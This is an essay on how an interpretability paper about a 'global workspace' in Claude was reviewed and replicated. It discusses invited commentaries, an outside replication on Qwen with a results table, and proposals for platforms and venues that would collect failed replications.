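Another new test used a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The researchers removed "France" from the early workspace layers. The model could still name the country when asked, but when told to avoid naming it, it failed about five times as often. The intervention is impressive because it separates two tasks that use the same concept. Dehaene and Naccache put the results that followed their first draft in italics, so readers can see which experiments came after which question more easily than in most ordinary reviews. Dehaene also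 acknowledges using Claude to help draft the commentary, which is itself about Claude.

The second commentary, by Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study possible AI consciousness, separates three claims:

1. Some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report.
2. These representations form one connected stream.
3. The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes.

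They find strong evidence for the first claim but aren't fully convinced of the second. Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens directions have unusually wide influence inside the model, which would fit a shared workspace. However, the lens selects directions by their effect on later output, so one would expect it to find influential ones even if they had little else in common. A reviewer could make this objection from the PDF alone, and it applies to any display that selects items by one measure and then presents a related measure as a discovery.

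Nanda published his commentary as *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat some of the experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated |
| Recognising words with typos | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
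| Reporting a concept that the researchers swapped in | Weak positive effect |
| Identifying a concept from associated words | Low scores, which Nanda attributes to a test that allowed only one correct answer |
| Factual questions that need two steps | Weak effect; swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning rhymes in poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

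Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate. But poetry and arithmetic, which were among the results he found most persuasive in the original paper, worked poorly, and so did the two-step questions. He suggests that his team may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable. Either could be right, and nobody outside Anthropic can settle this by rerunning the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The review also doesn't state in advance which experiments were core or what score would count as success. The replication is decent evidence that the lens finds meaningful concepts in a second model, but much weaker evidence that this model uses them for multi-step reasoning.

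Others can try the method themselves, because Anthropic released code for the main methods and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration that uses open-weight models. The method also needs few prompts and little compute. The paper's tests suggest that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand, and Nanda's team used 25. They also built a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters using four prompts, which took about an hour on eight graphics cards. A journal reviewer with access to a university cluster could do something similar on a smaller model.

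### Who gets to comment

Anthropic chose all the invited commentators, and none of them could have blocked the paper. It deserves credit for publishing their reservations. But a company can choose people who are likely to be constructive, and readers don't know who declined or whom it decided not to ask. Anthropic could adopt Distill's solution and let an independent acting editor choose at least one commentator.

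Other people responded uninvited. *J-Space*, a post on the AI site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences. A much more hostile essay, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, argues that the paper's measure of consciousness is unfalsifiable. Gurnee and colleagues say they take no position on subjective experience, so this objection applies more to how they frame their results than to their interventions.

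The essay also says the paper is too big for a critic to address quickly, which seems fair. Dehaene and Naccache had several rounds of discussion with the researchers before publication, while an uninvited critic starts on the day the paper appears, when it gets most of its public attention. Publishing the invited comments a few weeks later, together with the best uninvited ones, would reduce the invited commentators' advantage.

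### A permanent place for failed replications

Comments on a paper soon scatter across forums, social media and private messages. Lan and colleagues want a platform where researchers can attach comments to a paper, or to a single claim in it, at any time. Users could post critiques, negative results, replications and unfinished experiments for others to continue. For example, Nanda's failed experiments on poetry and arithmetic could be posted beside the original claims, and a team with a more capable open model could continue them.

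The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. For example, the random-weight results could have triggered a warning on every paper that relied on automatic label scores. Lan and colleagues propose that software could estimate how far each claim's probability should fall, with the estimates serving only as suggestions. A list of affected papers would be useful enough and wouldn't give a false impression of precision.

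Checking someone else's small result takes time and brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope to change this with public profiles that show a person's reviews, replications and partial contributions, much as GitHub profiles show programmers' code. This will work only if employers and grant committees start to value such a record. The researchers admit that they don't yet have the active users the platform needs, and they plan to test the idea with surveys and workshops. They cite the forum LessWrong as a sign that people will discuss interpretability papers without pay. People do, but mostly when the papers already interest them.

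The proposal includes trending topics, recommendations and votes, which tend to send people to work that is already popular. Readers could choose to see every comment, hide those with many downvotes, or see only comments from verified experts. These filters help people read a long discussion, but don't bring anyone to a paper that has none. An obscure display with serious errors would have an empty page, which a hurried reader could mistake for evidence that reviewers had found no errors. The platform could avoid this by stating how many people had checked each claim and what they had opened.

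Lan and colleagues also suggest that a language model could judge whether a voter has given a logical reason, and that the platform could give more weight to votes that pass. This might discourage thoughtless votes, but it could also favour people who write well over people who are right. Expert verification would rely on reputation and references, so newcomers with good criticisms could struggle to get noticed.

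Nobody would have to answer criticism before publishing, and other researchers could build on a false claim for months before anyone posted a correction. Lan and colleagues accept this because they intend the platform to complement peer review and to help authors improve drafts before submitting them. The objection is stronger against the proposal by Distill's editors to replace journals with self-publication for most papers. A conference could connect the platform to peer review by requiring authors to respond to any failed replication posted there of a result their submission relies on.

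### VISxAI and the ICLR blog track

Two existing venues offer some of this on a smaller scale. Distill's editors recommended one of them, VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation for AI explainability, to people writing interactive articles. The workshop favours articles that explain a technique or model well, so its reviewers have good reason to open the display but less reason to test a new scientific claim.

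The ICLR blog track is better suited to re-examining other people's results. Its posts often discuss published papers, and in past years its organisers have asked authors to declare conflicts of interest with the researchers they write about. A careful failed replication could therefore become a reviewed publication and receive a decision, which Lan and colleagues' platform would not provide. But the track runs on a conference timetable, and someone still has to choose to do the replication.

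### Which claims each arrangement checks best

| Arrangement | Claim it checks best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distill's public peer review | The pattern is there | Reviewers received the working display, and readers could correct it later |
| Distill's discussion article | The label is right | Experts had time to test other explanations of the result |
| Anthropic's invited commentary | The model uses it | Commentators could ask people with access to the model for new interventions |
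| Outside replication with released code | It holds in other models | Anyone can run the method on an open-weight model |
| Lan and colleagues' platform | The label is right, if people take part | Counterexamples from different datasets could accumulate in one place |
| VISxAI | The pattern is there | Reviewers judge the interactive article itself |
| ICLR blog track | It holds in other models, when a post includes a replication | Authors can publish a re-examination of someone else's result |

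None of these arrangements reliably checks whether a pattern is typical. Commentators usually examine what interests them, and they may choose their examples the same way. Nanda's team state that they hand-picked the example outputs for an extra finding about how Qwen interprets ambiguous sentences. The organiser of the comments could ask one commentator to judge a random sample from the display.
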